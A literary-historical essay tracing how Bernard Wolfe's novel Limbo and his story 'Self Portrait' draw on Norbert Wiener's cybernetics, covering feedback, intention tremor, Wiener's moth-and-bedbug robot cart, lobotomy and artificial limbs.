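# Bernard Wolfe's "Limbo" and Norbert Wiener's cybernetics

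## What happens in "Limbo", and what did Wiener mean by cybernetics?

Random House published *Limbo*, a satirical science-fiction novel by the American writer Bernard Wolfe, in 1952. Most of it takes place in 1990, some years after a nuclear war run by two computers, in a society where men have their own arms and legs cut off so that they can never fight again. Much of the novel's talk about machines, nerves and artificial limbs draws on cybernetics, the name that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues chose in 1947 for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Wiener had written two books on the subject by the time *Limbo* came out, one technical and one for the general public.

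Wolfe (1915–1985) took a degree in psychology at Yale and in 1937 spent eight months in Mexico as secretary and bodyguard to the exiled revolutionary Leon Trotsky. During the Second World War he wrote about science for *Popular Science Monthly* and *Mechanix Illustrated*. In 1950 he became a patient of the psychoanalyst Edmund Bergler, who held that people unconsciously seek their own suffering. Bergler's theory, which he called "psychic masochism", takes up nearly as much of the novel as cybernetics does.

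### The plot

In Wolfe's imagined history, East and West are fighting a Third World War by 1972, and each side obeys a strategy computer called EMSIAC. The name echoes ENIAC, the American military computer that the public first saw in 1946. Dr Martine, a neurosurgeon, treats the wounded at an air base in Africa. He also keeps a notebook of bitter jokes, some written as imaginary conversations with a patient he calls Babyface, a maimed bomber pilot and one of the great mass killers of history. The literary scholar Ryder (2020), in *EMSIAC Wars*, dates Martine's escape to 19 October 1972. Martine steals a plane, leaving the notebook behind, and smashes the printer through which EMSIAC is ordering him back. He gets away just before a bombing raid hits the base.

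Martine comes down on an uncharted island in the Indian Ocean. The islanders, the Mandunji, dread aggression and treat it with Mandunga, a brain operation much like a lobotomy. Martine takes over the surgery, telling himself that patients would otherwise die of infection and botched work. He marries an islander, Ooda, and they have a son, Rambo. The first chapter, available on BingeBooks' *Limbo* page, shows what his operations do. A young man named Notoa, once a brawler, now guards the door of the cave where Martine operates. He paints birds on bark, cannot remember why he used to hit his relatives, and struggles to make a fist. He tells a visiting elder, "I want to sleep all the time."

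After eighteen years of this, a party of athletes lands on the island. Each has four artificial limbs and wears the letter M on their clothes, and they say they are on a training cruise for the Olympic Games. Martine decides to leave. Ryder thinks he fears being exposed as a deserter, while the reviewer Laz (2012), in *Bernard Wolfe's Limbo*, thinks Martine hardly knows why he goes.

He travels to the Inland Strip, which is what remains of the United States after bombs destroyed both coasts. The ruling creed there and in the rival East Union is Immob, short for immobilization. Its followers reason that men without limbs cannot make war. A man who has had limbs removed voluntarily is called a vol-amp, and his rank rises with the number he has given up. In *How We Became Posthuman*, the literary critic Hayles (1999) describes ambitious executives giving up all four limbs and janitors settling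 for the loss of one. Women and Black people cannot become vol-amps. Immob has also split into two parties. The "pro-pros" replace their missing limbs with pros, powered artificial limbs that are stronger and quicker than flesh. The "anti-pros" consider this a betrayal of Immob, and they lie limbless in baskets, preaching through microphones, while women look after them.

The slogans sound familiar to Martine, and it takes him most of the book to learn why. In his wartime notebook he had joked that if people were masochistic enough to keep making wars, they might skip the war and volunteer for the wounds. He had also supplied slogans, among them "pacifism means passivity". Helder, his bunkmate at the air base, who had no sense of irony, found the notebook and published it with solemn commentary. The movement that followed made Helder president of the Inland Strip. The M on the athletes' clothes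 stands for Martine. Martine, Laz reports, compares his joke to Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, the 1729 satire that recommends eating the children of the Irish poor, but in Wolfe's world readers carry out what Martine proposed.

Immob has replaced war with an Olympic contest between East and West. The Inland Strip has always won because it has better engineers, but in 1990 the East Union wins every event. The two sides are already quarrelling over columbium (now called niobium), a rare metal needed for the artificial limbs. The East Union's leader, Vishinu, claims the world's whole supply, arguing that his side's superior cybernetics gives it the right. At the closing ceremony, his athletes reveal arms that end in guns and open fire on the Inland Strip's officials. Helder strikes back at once with weapons he has been stockpiling all along.

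Martine returns to the capital during the bombing. On the way he finds Tom, the son he left in America, now a limbless anti-pro mangled by flying glass, and shoots him to end his pain. He gets in to see Helder by alluding to a secret they share: as a student Helder raped a nurse, Rosemary, who then killed herself, and Martine gave him a false alibi. Helder confesses that he prepared for war while preaching peace. Theo, who was Babyface in the notebook and is now an apostle of Immob, kills Helder and flies back to the island with Martine. There Rambo calls for an end to the lobotomies and says that people need to learn to understand jokes. According to Griffin's summary in *Limbo by Bernard Wolfe* (2019), Martine concludes that only self-knowledge and force of will can hold the masochistic impulse in check, and that attacking it through amputation or lobotomy is the worst masochism of all.

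### Wiener's war work and his two books

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) earned his doctorate at Harvard at nineteen and taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1919. His work on cybernetics began with a gunnery problem. By 1940 bombers flew at an appreciable fraction of the speed of the shells fired at them, so gunners had to aim at where the plane would be when the shell arrived. The simplest way to predict that position is to assume the plane will fly straight, but a pilot under fire will swerve.

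The pilot cannot swerve as he likes, however. Wiener lists the limits in *Cybernetics*: too sharp a turn will knock the pilot unconscious or break up the plane, the controls take time to change the plane's position, and a frightened man tends to repeat the manoeuvres he learned in training. The plane's past track therefore contains some information about its future track, and Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow set out to build a device that would extract it. In their early designs, the better an apparatus followed a smooth curve, the more violently a small roughness in the curve set it oscillating, and the longer the oscillation took to die out. They solved the mathematical problem by taking the statistics of typical tracks as given and finding the operation on past data that minimized the average squared error of prediction.

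The predictor failed as a weapon. Wiener reports that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify building special apparatus, although the theory proved useful elsewhere. The historian Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project "was not a success". But working on it had made Wiener and Bigelow treat the gunner and the pilot as parts of one system with the gun and the plane, so they had to describe human action in engineering terms. After the war Wiener refused to do any more military work, and most of his scientific colleagues thought him eccentric for it.

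*Cybernetics* (1948) is the technical book. It covers statistical mechanics, the theory of prediction, computing machines and the nervous system, and several chapters require university mathematics. In the chapter on feedback, Wiener admits that putting the matter in ordinary words would take long paraphrases that a layman could scarcely follow. A layman could read the introduction, though, which ends with a long, gloomy passage on what the new machines might do to society.

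That passage grew into a book. Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, dropped the mathematics and wrote for the general reader, to explain what machines might soon do and "to warn against the dangers of a purely selfish exploitation of these possibilities". He called the book a protest against organizations in which all orders come from above and none return. The edition matters for a comparison with Wolfe, because only the 1950 text was in print when he was writing, and most people now read the 1954 revision. Steve Heims, who introduced a later reprint of the revision, finds it more philosophical and less political, and misses the bluntness of the original.

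### Feedback, homeostasis and the trembling hand

The word "cybernetics" comes from the Greek for steersman, and one of Wiener's first examples is a ship's steering engine. The helmsman turns the wheel, and the engine moves the rudder until the rudder's angle matches the wheel's. To do this, the engine needs a continuous reading of the difference between the two angles. By feedback, Wiener means using the difference between the intended motion and the actual one as the input to the next movement. A household thermostat does the same with temperature. People also use feedback when they pick up a pencil. They don't decide which muscles to contract, but the hand moves so that the remaining distance keeps shrinking. The nervous system needs information about that distance from the eyes or from the sense of position in the joints and muscles.

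Homeostasis is feedback that a system uses to keep its own condition within limits. The physiologist Walter Cannon, whose former colleague Arturo Rosenblueth was Wiener's chief collaborator, had written the standard book on it. The limits can be narrow. According to Wiener, a change of half a degree centigrade in body temperature is generally a sign of illness, and a lasting change of five degrees is scarcely compatible with life. The body must also keep its blood pressure, blood acidity and calcium level within limits, and Wiener compares the whole system to the thermostats and governors of a large chemical plant. These feedbacks differ from those that guide a reaching hand mainly in being slower, because many of them work through glands, hormones and smooth muscle.

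Feedback can also go wrong, as simple arithmetic can show, using illustrative numbers that are not Wiener's. Suppose a person's hand is 8 units short of a glass. The person moves it to remove a fraction *k* of the error, measures the error again, and repeats the process by the same rule. Each error is then (1 − *k*) times the one before.

| *k* | Each error is multiplied by | Successive errors | Result |
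|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | The hand closes in from one side |
| 1.8 | −0.8 | 8, −6.4, 5.12, −4.1 | It overshoots, and the swings die away |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | It overshoots, and the swings grow |

A minus sign means the hand has gone past the glass. At *k* = 1 it would arrive in one movement, and at *k* = 2 it would swing for ever between 8 and −8. In all three rows the reading is accurate and each correction points the right way. The last row fails because the corrections are too large and there is a delay between readings, during which the hand completes a whole movement.

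Wiener's own treatment covers any linear system, meaning one in which adding two inputs adds the two outputs. Let *A* stand for what a motor does to its input, and let the loop subtract λ times the output from the original input. The whole loop then behaves like *A*/(1 + λ*A*). Wiener plots a curve from the motor's response at every frequency, and whether the loop settles depends on where the number −1/λ lies relative to that curve. If −1/λ is inside the curve, the system goes into "unrestrained and increasing oscillation". If it is outside, the feedback is stable. If it is on the curve, an oscillation will usually continue without growing, as at *k* = 2.

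Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether there was a disease in which a patient who reaches for something overshoots and falls into uncontrollable oscillation, as a rudder can. Rosenblueth immediately said yes. Physicians called it purpose tremor, also commonly known as intention tremor, and it often accompanied injury to the cerebellum. Wiener describes a patient with this tremor who seems healthy while sitting still. When offered a cigarette, he swings his hand past it, then back past it the other way, and keeps swinging. If he tries to drink a glass of water, he empties it before it reaches his mouth. His muscles are strong and his sense of position is intact. Wiener thinks he probably fails to proportion his response to the reading, which in the illustration means that *k* has become too large. Wiener compares him with a second patient, who has a spinal cord damaged by syphilis and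 must watch his own legs in order to walk. The second patient's problem is a missing reading rather than the size of the correction.

Wiener saw Rosenblueth's answer as a "most significant confirmation" of this explanation, but it showed only that a disease exists which looks like an over-corrected machine. Hayles points out that arguments of this kind are weak where they treat a model that reproduces a behaviour as an account of the unknown mechanism behind it. Wiener did have stronger evidence from a related case. In 1946 he and Rosenblueth studied clonus, a rhythmic contraction of an overloaded muscle, in cats. They applied engineers' methods for analysing faulty control systems to separate measurements on nerve and muscle, and calculated a rhythm of about 13.9 beats a second. The muscles mostly beat between 12 and 17 times a second, with extremes of 7 and 30. The calculation was a quantitative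 success, but it concerned a reflex of the spinal cord rather than a reaching hand, and the two men held back from publishing until they could repeat the result.

### The novel's reception

Reviewers in the 1950s disagreed about *Limbo*. Anthony Boucher and J. Francis McComas, the editors of *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*, called it a "pretentious hodgepodge" in February 1953. A year later, P. Schuyler Miller, in *Astounding Science Fiction*, called it a "colossus of a novel" but complained of its "endless talk". The complaint is fair. Even Laz, who loves the book, says that Martine's musings take up much of it. The British novelist J. G. Ballard more than once called it the greatest American science-fiction novel and credited it with encouraging him to start writing fiction. The SF Encyclopedia's *Wolfe, Bernard* entry ranks it as "perhaps the finest sf novel of ideas" of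 its decade, while Glenn (2016), in *Golden Age Sci-Fi 75 (24)*, calls it "a tedious, aggravating work of genius". Recent critics object more to its treatment of women than to the talk. Martine rapes an artist named Neen to reassure himself of his manhood, and Wolfe has her enjoy it. Hayles, who thinks the novel brilliant in places, reports that some of her students remember little else about the book.

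## How do we know what Wolfe took from Wiener?

### The author's note

Wolfe closed *Limbo* with an afterword, "Author's Notes and Warnings", in which he named the books that had influenced him. Hayles and Laz both quote passages from it in which Wolfe warns readers not to take his 1990 as a forecast. Anyone who "paints a picture" of a coming year is kidding, he says, and all such writing is "essentially satiric (today-centered), not utopic (tomorrow-centered)". His own subject is "the overtone and undertow of now", and he chose 1990 because the implications of a year like 1950 would take decades to show. Their quotations differ slightly. In Hayles's version, the writer is dressing up something "in the present or past", while Laz's version mentions only the present.

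Wolfe also calls the novel a "grab bag of ideas" in circulation at mid-century. Laz lists Wiener's cybernetics among its contents, along with ENIAC, Freud's *Civilization and Its Discontents*, A. E. van Vogt's science-fiction novel *The World of Null-A*, Mann and Dostoyevsky. He adds that the novel mentions most of these sources and that Wolfe refers to them directly in the afterword. Hayles recommends Carolyn Geduld's 1972 biography of Wolfe for the influence of Bergler, Wolfe's psychoanalyst.

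The note is the best evidence of a debt to Wiener, because Wolfe acknowledges the debt in it. According to Hayles, Wolfe cites *Cybernetics* there, and the novel often alludes to Wiener. She also says that Wolfe follows the argument of *Cybernetics* "down to particular phrasings", though she gives no examples at that point. But a list of influences doesn't show which idea came from which book, and an idea already circulating in 1950 could have reached Wolfe by several routes.

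If Wolfe cites only *Cybernetics*, a debt to *The Human Use of Human Beings* has to be shown from his fiction. Hayles says in an endnote that he "probably also read" the second book, but offers no argument. Testing her guess requires finding something in Wolfe's fiction that Wiener published in 1950 and could not have put in the 1948 book. Lobotomy does not meet that test, because Hayles finds Wiener attacking it in both books. Intention tremor is not enough on its own either, because Wiener describes it at length in *Cybernetics*. Better evidence comes from a short story that Wolfe published shortly before the novel.

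### "Self Portrait"

Wolfe (1951) tried out several of the novel's ideas in *Self Portrait*, a story in the November issue of *Galaxy Science Fiction*. The story is the diary of Oliver Parks, a young cyberneticist who arrives in Princeton in October 1959. Cyberneticists have taken over the institute where Einstein worked, got rid of the poets and Egyptologists, and renamed it the Institute for Advanced Cybernetics Studies. Parks longs to join MS, a secret section that everyone in his field gossips about, but the director gives him the artificial-leg laboratory instead.

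Len Ellsom, a rival from Parks's student days, is already in MS. Parks was more or less engaged to a woman named Marilyn until she followed Ellsom to New York, and he insists in his diary that he has forgotten all about it. One night Ellsom gets drunk and tells him that MS is building a machine to direct wars. Parks later buys Ellsom several Martinis and asks about his friend Steve Lundy, then tells the director that Ellsom has been drinking and talking too much, "with all sorts of people". Security men arrest Ellsom and Lundy. Parks testifies against Ellsom and complains that his old classmate has put him in an "ethical spot". He also persuades the director to delay the arrest of Kujack, the legless veteran who tests his inventions, until Kujack has performed for the press. Parks sees nothing wrong with any of this, and by the end of December he expects a transfer to MS and has a date with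 Marilyn for New Year's Eve.

The story already contains much of *Limbo*. Parks's laboratory builds "pros", and Lundy calls the war machine Emsiac, a name he gets by imagining ENIAC converted into a "Strategy Integrator and Computer". The closest link is a joke that Ellsom and Kujack make while drunk. They complain that war is a steamroller which never consults the people it flattens, and propose that the two sides calculate their casualties in advance and then call for volunteers. Each man would receive injuries according to "not his economic need, but his masochistic need", which Ellsom calls "Marx corrected by Freud". In a passage from the novel that Laz quotes, Martine makes the same joke in his notebook in almost the same words, including the steamroller and the line about Marx and Freud. Whichever version Wolfe drafted first, he used the same material for both, so the story's evidence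 of what he had read is relevant to the novel too.

Ellsom mentions Wiener several times, calling him the founder of cybernetics, crediting him with announcing that a chess-playing machine was feasible, and saying that he warned of a machine for running wars. He also sees "a touch of Norbert Wiener" in Lundy, who fought in Spain, fell out with the Communists there for asking questions, and now goes to sea occasionally and reads a great deal. Ellsom says that Wiener used to ask "damned iconoclastic questions for a cyberneticist" and that Lundy "knows Wiener's books by heart".

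The plural "books" suggests that Wolfe probably knew *Cybernetics* had a successor. By November 1951 Wiener had published two books on cybernetics. He had also published treatises on the Fourier integral and on time series, but a man like Lundy is unlikely to have memorized those. However, the story takes place in 1959, by which time Wiener might have published more books, and Ellsom's praise of a friend is not a reliable record of what Wolfe had read.

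Parks's definition of cybernetics also points to Wiener. He writes that it is "simply the science of building machines" that duplicate and improve on an animal's organs, based on what is known of "communication and control in the animal". The last phrase echoes the subtitle of Wiener's 1948 book, *Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine*. Parks means the building of machines, however, whereas Wiener meant the study of animals and machines together. Hayles reads the passage as evidence that Wolfe understood both the potential and the limits of Wiener's method. Wolfe may have, but the story mocks Parks, and his narrow idea of the subject could be part of the satire.

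### The moth and the bedbug

The best evidence that Wolfe drew on Wiener's 1950 book is Parks's earlier career. Parks made his name with robot insects fitted with photoelectric cells. Some were attracted to light like moths, and others avoided it like bedbugs. The director praises him for inducing a "nervous breakdown" in them and proving that their oscillations matched those of people with intention tremor and Parkinson's disease.

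Wiener had such a machine. In the 1954 text of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he writes that he and Jerome Wiesner, an electronics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discussed building it, and that Henry Singleton did the work. It was a three-wheeled cart with a motor on the rear axle and a tiller to steer the front wheel. Two forward-facing photoelectric cells covered the left and right sides. A circuit compared their outputs, and the amplified difference turned the tiller, so the cart swung towards the brighter side until the two cells balanced. With the output reversed, it turned away from the light. Wiener and his colleagues called it the Moth when it steered towards light and the Bedbug when it steered away.

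With the amplifier turned up too far, the cart overshot and swerved back in ever wider swings as it pursued or avoided the light. Wiener calls this a close analogue of intention tremor. A second feedback loop controlled the tiller's position. He compares it with postural feedback, which keeps joints not directly involved in a movement under mild tension. With this loop turned up too far, the tiller shook when there was no light and the cart therefore had no purpose.

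Wiener likens the second kind of shaking to Parkinson's disease. A patient in the early stages trembles at rest but steadies when he moves deliberately, and Wiener says that such a patient can even be a successful eye surgeon. According to Wiener, the feedback that guides a deliberate movement works against the postural feedback and may weaken it enough to stop it oscillating. The United States Army Medical Corps photographed the cart so that its neurologists could compare it with real cases of tremor.

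Wolfe's version has two insects, one drawn to light and one repelled by it, and the same two diseases, a combination too particular to be a coincidence. He made few changes. Parks has separate robots instead of Wiener's single cart with two settings, and the director says "proved", whereas Wiener was demonstrating a theory that he, Rosenblueth and Bigelow had already worked out on paper. Wolfe, or at least Parks, is also less careful about the difference between the tremors. When one of the experimental legs hangs from Kujack's stump and quivers, Parks compares it to a bedbug with "a bad case of intention tremor". Shaking in a hanging limb is closer to Wiener's description of Parkinson's disease, unless Kujack was trying to move it.

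The machine can't have come from *Cybernetics*. Wiener says he and his colleagues knew the theory well before they built a working model, and *Wiener's Moth “Palomilla”*, a page on the robot-history site Cyberneticzoo, dates the cart to 1949.

### Which edition, and could Wolfe have read about it elsewhere?

A passage first printed in 1954 could not have influenced a story of 1951, so it matters whether the moth and bedbug were already in the first edition. The evidence that they were is good but indirect. *Wiener's Moth “Palomilla”* includes a passage labelled as from the 1950 edition, in which Wiener reports a recent letter from the British neurologist Grey Walter about "the moth" or "bedbug". He writes as if readers already know the machine, so a description must have come earlier in the book. He also says he does not know how Walter's similar machine produces its behaviour. In a passage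 that the compiler assigns to a later edition, he knows more, and explains that each of Walter's machines carries a light to stimulate the others. This change in what he knew fits an early date for the passage about the letter.

The labels need some caution, since the compiler dates the later edition to 1952, but the revision came out in 1954. The page also reprints a biographer's chapter that quotes Wiener on postural feedback and cites page 164 of a 1950 work. The quotation is on page 164 of the 1954 revision, so the biographer was probably using the later text, and his citation can't settle the date of the passage. Even so, the first edition very probably included the moth and bedbug. It presumably also included the two tremors, since Wiener and his colleagues built the machine to demonstrate them.

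Wolfe might instead have read about the cart in the press. He had written popular science himself, and the cart had received some publicity. In May 1950, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology staged Karel Čapek's robot play *R.U.R.* in Boston, and Wiener gave a prologue. When he clapped and called "Here, Palomilla!", the cart, named with the Spanish word for a grain moth, came out from behind a curtain and followed an assistant's flashlight. Paul Mandel reported in the *Harvard Crimson* that Palomilla stalled often and once ran back into the curtain. *Wiener's Moth “Palomilla”* reprints his article. Mandel didn't mention a bedbug, flight from light, tremor or disease, so Wolfe couldn't have built Parks's robots from that report alone.

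A fuller press report may have existed. The Cyberneticzoo page includes photographs of the cart credited to *Life*, and a magazine writer could have taken the medical comparison directly from Wiener. But Wiener's book is the only known source from before the story that is likely to have contained the whole combination. This and Ellsom's remark about Wiener's "books" make it probable that Wolfe read *The Human Use of Human Beings*, as Hayles guesses.

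Anyone comparing the two books needs to check which text of Wiener's they have. The first edition had 241 pages, and the website Monoskop links to a copy. The Da Capo paperback reprints the 1954 text, although Open Library lists it under a work dated 1950. A 75th-anniversary edition appeared in 2025, but the anniversary counts from 1950 whichever text the publisher used.

The editions differ in content as well as wording. Heims says in his introduction that several chapters are essentially unchanged, but that Wiener reorganized the book and added work he had learned of only in the early 1950s. In the chapter on automatic factories, Wiener says that he has attended two large meetings of business managers since the first edition and is no longer as "thoroughly pessimistic" as he was. Wolfe could not have read that sentence before he published *Limbo*, so a critic who used it to show that Wolfe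 was gloomier than Wiener would be comparing the novel with Wiener's later opinion. The editions of *Limbo* also differ. According to the SF Encyclopedia, the 1961 Penguin paperback, *Limbo '90*, is a cut version.

### "The Brain"

Hayles suggests one more source, a short story called "The Brain" that Wiener published under the pseudonym "W. Norbert". A doctor brings a mental patient with amnesia to a scientists' dinner club. The patient faints, and as he comes round with the help of drugs, he remembers that he was once a physician. A gangster known as the Brain had killed his wife and left his child severely brain-damaged in a hit-and-run accident. Later, the physician had to operate on the gangster for a bullet wound in the head and secretly lobotomized him. The police caught the gangster because he had become stupid. Hayles compares the physician with Martine.

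Hayles says only that Wolfe "may have been familiar" with the story, and the dates make even that doubtful. She cites it from *Crossroads in Time*, an anthology she dates to 1950. According to the *Wiener, Norbert* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, "The Brain" first appeared in *Technical Engineering News* in April 1952, and the anthology followed in 1953. The encyclopedia's dates are more credible because they account for both the magazine and the anthology, and because the encyclopedia is a specialist reference work. Hayles can also be loose with details. For instance, she puts Martine's island in the Pacific, while Laz places it off Madagascar.

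On the encyclopedia's dates, "The Brain" came out five months after "Self Portrait" and in the same year as *Limbo*. By then Wolfe had probably written most or all of his novel, which runs to more than 400 pages. A typescript of the story survives among Wiener's papers, but nothing suggests that Wolfe saw the story before publication. The story also bears only a slight resemblance to the novel. Wiener's physician takes revenge on one man, while Martine spends eighteen years operating on islanders who have done him no harm. Wolfe didn't need the story, since Wiener had already attacked lobotomy in *Cybernetics*, which Wolfe names in his afterword.

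## What does the novel do with feedback, homeostasis and artificial limbs?

### Calm by surgery

Wiener attacks lobotomy in a chapter of *Cybernetics* that compares mental illness with faults in computing machines. He thought that some memories exist as signals that keep circulating among the brain's nerve cells, and that a worry of this kind may draw in more and more cells until too few remain for ordinary thinking. A computer can get stuck in a similar loop. Its engineers first try clearing it of information, then shake it or give it a strong electrical impulse, and as a last resort disconnect the faulty part. A living brain never clears itself completely, though it comes closest in sleep. Shock treatment resembles the electrical impulse, and lobotomy, in which a surgeon removes or isolates part of the prefrontal lobe, resembles disconnecting the faulty part.

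Wiener accepted that lobotomy relieves pathological worry. He wrote that it does this by damaging the capacity to keep worrying about anything, which another profession calls the conscience, and that it also weakens the ability to keep in mind a situation that is not present. He suspected that the operation was popular partly because it made patients easier to look after, and remarked that "killing them makes their custodial care still easier".

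According to Hayles's chapter *From Hyphen to Splice*, the islanders in the novel use the Mandunga operation to quiet the "tonus" of antisocial people. Physiologists use the word for the mild muscular tension that, in Wiener's account, postural feedback maintains. Notoa can hardly make a fist after his operation, and seems to have lost some of this tension as well as his anger. But "tonus" was an ordinary medical term, so its use doesn't prove that Wolfe took it from Wiener.

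Martine also uses the operations for research, mapping which parts of the brain do what. He finds that he can't remove some traits separately, however deeply he cuts. Removing aggression also removes eroticism, and creativity disappears along with violence, though some apparently survives, since Notoa paints birds on bark. Wiener makes a similar objection, that the cut that stops the worry also damages the conscience. Martine keeps operating despite what he finds. Ryder compares this with his war service, when he patched up soldiers so that they could go back and fight, and finds him complicit both times.

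Hayles connects Mandunga with the prestige of homeostasis at the Macy conferences, where, from 1946 onwards, Wiener and his colleagues discussed feedback with psychologists and anthropologists. Yet Mandunga is an odd kind of homeostasis, because the islanders remove the thing that drifts instead of correcting the drift, as a thermostat does.

Wiener says that small, long-established communities have a good deal of homeostasis. People see what their neighbours do and respond to it. They forgive someone who has offended once or twice, but public opinion presses a man who habitually overreaches until he changes or leaves. Wiener includes the villages of "primitive savages", whose strangest customs, he says, generally have some regulating value. Wolfe's islanders would fit this description if they kept the peace by custom alone, without surgery.

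Wiener believes that large societies have almost no homeostasis. He uses game theory to argue that free competition does not steady a market. When many players compete, they form coalitions, and these usually end in betrayal. If the players tire of this and agree to live in peace, the greatest reward goes to whoever picks the right moment to break the agreement. Wiener finds the same instability in politics, diplomacy and "the wars which everyone loses".

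Immob is supposed to supply the missing homeostasis by making each citizen harmless through amputation and giving East and West a safe way to compete in the Olympic Games. But Vishinu's athletes open fire at the closing ceremony, making him like the player in Wiener's passage who chooses his moment to cheat. Nothing shows that Wolfe had this passage in mind, and Wiener is describing games with many players, whereas the novel has two powers. Still, both men expected that if peace depended on everyone keeping a bargain, whoever broke it first would benefit.

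Some of Wiener's friends hoped that cybernetics would cure society's ills. He compared them to the mice who agree that someone should put a bell on the cat, and asked who was going to do it. In the novel, the dangerous disarm themselves. Under Immob they have their limbs amputated, but most then replace them with better artificial ones. According to Hayles, the amputees grew bored and restless lying about with nothing to do, so the majority party approved artificial limbs. She finds that throughout the book someone cuts away a part to make a whole, and what remains divides again. The islanders cut out aggression and lose the trait paired with it. The bombs cut America down to the Inland Strip, whose people then cut off their limbs and split into pro-pros and anti-pros. According to a review on the science-fiction site Worlds Without End, Immob is no better than lobotomy, because both remove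 good traits along with the bad.

### War as a disorder of movement

Most of Wiener's examples of faulty feedback in people and animals are faults of movement: the hand that swings past the cigarette, the man who must watch his own legs, the cat's twitching muscle. Hayles adds that Wiener describes even thinking as a kind of movement across the junctions between nerve cells. She suggests that nothing could be more cybernetic than to treat war as a disorder of movement too. Immob treats war this way, and one of its slogans is "No Demobilization without Immobilization".

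Immob's treatment is much cruder than anything Wiener's theory suggests. An engineer would treat a tremor by making the corrections smaller, but Immob stops correcting altogether. In the example of the hand 8 units short of a glass, this means setting *k*, the fraction of the error that each movement removes, to 0. The error stays at 8, so the hand stops swinging but never reaches the glass. The limbless anti-pros live like this in their baskets, and a woman has to bring them water.

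Hayles thinks Wiener encouraged the idea that curing a disorder of movement can cure whatever is wrong with the patient, and says he showed how intention tremor could be cured. Wiener doesn't claim that much. His robot cart reproduced the tremor, but he reports no cured patients. If Wolfe is mocking a doctrine that better control of movement will make people well, he is mocking what an enthusiast might have read into *Cybernetics* more than what Wiener wrote.

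The pros bring the disorder back. Hayles reports that the join between nerve and machine is imperfect, so under stress the pros are apt to go out of control and smash whatever is nearby. Women refuse to have sex with men who are wearing them. The obvious parallel is the overloaded feedback of intention tremor, but *Cybernetics* contains another possible model, in a passage about telephone exchanges. Suppose a call has to pass through five switches that fail independently. If each switch works 98 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of calls get through. If each works 87 per cent of the time, only about half do. A long chain can therefore seem reliable until the load rises a little, and then fail badly. Wiener thought that the human brain, with its long chains of nerve cells, worked close to that point. The pros fail in a similar way, since they perform well enough to win Olympic events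 but go out of control under stress.

These accidents count against the Immob movement's assumption that violence depends on the arm, whichever model Wolfe had in mind, if he had one. When a tense man's plastic arm smashes the furniture, the tension comes from the man, and cutting off his original arm did not relieve it.

### A leg that kicks and a leg that feels

Wiener's interest in artificial limbs was practical. He writes in *Cybernetics* that an amputee loses the support of the missing part, the power of its muscles, and every sensation that came from it. Limb-makers tried to replace the support and the power. They could ignore sensation in a peg leg, because a rigid rod has no joints and the wearer can feel its position through the stump. But someone wearing a leg with a moving knee and ankle cannot adequately sense where the joints are, so he walks unsteadily on rough ground, much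 like a patient who has lost the sense of position in his legs. The problem is worse with an artificial arm, because losing a thumb alone takes away more sensation than losing a whole leg at the hip.

Wiener's remedy was to put strain or pressure gauges in the artificial joints and the sole of the foot, and have them drive vibrators on skin that could still feel. The patient would learn to use the signals without thinking, as a driver learns to handle a car. The device would not need wires connected to nerves. Wiener took the idea to what he called the proper authorities without success, and he admitted he didn't know whether someone had already tried it and found it impracticable. His group later tried a similar substitution for deaf people, turning speech into touch. Wiener reports six errors in a run of eighty random repetitions with a vocabulary of twelve words.

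Parks, the young cyberneticist in "Self Portrait", faces the same problem and gives up on sensation. He inherits a laboratory that has fitted permanent metal and plastic sockets into Kujack's stumps so that each new leg can snap into place. Twenty-three legs have already failed. His orders are to build a leg that feels touch, heat, cold, pain and its own position, responds to the brain, and outperforms the original. The twenty-fourth leg only quivers. When he asks Kujack to kick with the twenty-fifth, the big toe wriggles and the knee buckles.

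Parks then divides the work into K ("kinesthetic"), making a leg that moves well, and N ("neural"), connecting it to the nervous system. He thinks N might take "decades, centuries maybe", so he keeps K and gives N to his assistant. His new leg has its own motors and power supply. Kujack works it with push-buttons in his jacket pocket and walks within two hours. A month later he kicks a football 93 yards, a world record, in front of the press. The director of the institute tells the reporters that K matters much more than N to amputees.

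Wolfe has chosen Parks's words well. Wiener uses "kinesthetic" for the sense of position and movement that an amputee loses, while Parks uses it for the half of the project that leaves this sense out. Parks also overlooks Wiener's simpler solution of putting gauges in the foot and a vibrator on the thigh, because he takes N to require artificial nerve tissue. Hayles thinks Parks's retreat shows how speculative many of Wiener's claims were. On artificial limbs, though, Wiener had asked for less than Parks did. In the story, Parks stops because a leg that kicks will get his picture in the papers, and nothing suggests that Wiener's proposal would have failed.

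Thirty-one years after Parks's experiments, in *Limbo*, engineers have more or less solved N. The pros are made of plastic, run on atomic power and snap into permanent "bio-sockets". Hayles describes them as wired into the nervous system, so that man and limb form one circuit, though it malfunctions under stress. Wolfe doesn't have to explain how the engineers did this, but the plot depends on it, because an athlete who controlled his legs from his pocket could kick a football but could hardly win every event at the Games.

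Wiener wrote that machines of this kind might make up for the losses of the maimed and might also "give new and potentially dangerous powers to the already powerful". In Kujack's case, a single device does both. Immob drops the medical purpose, because its men give up healthy limbs. The SF Encyclopedia calls the pros "incapable of taking up arms", which is what Immob promises. Ryder's claim that the pros leave men better able to wage war is closer to what happens.

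The guns at the closing ceremony complete the reversal, but Wolfe prepares for them with a quarrel over columbium, the metal in the pros. For weeks before the Games, Vishinu hints that the Inland Strip is hoarding it. Better limbs bring victories, victories support a claim to more columbium, and more columbium would make more limbs. Men who gave up their limbs to end an arms race have therefore started another one over columbium. Each step pushes the next further in the same direction, whereas the feedback in a thermostat or a steam-engine governor opposes what the system is already doing.

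### The hyphen and the splice

Martine explains his failures in the operating cave with a theory that people are hyphenated, creative-destructive and peaceful-aggressive. He ended his wartime notebook with an enormous "NO", but he ends his later one with "YES" to affirm this double nature. His mother's maiden name was Noyes, which he reads as "No-yes".

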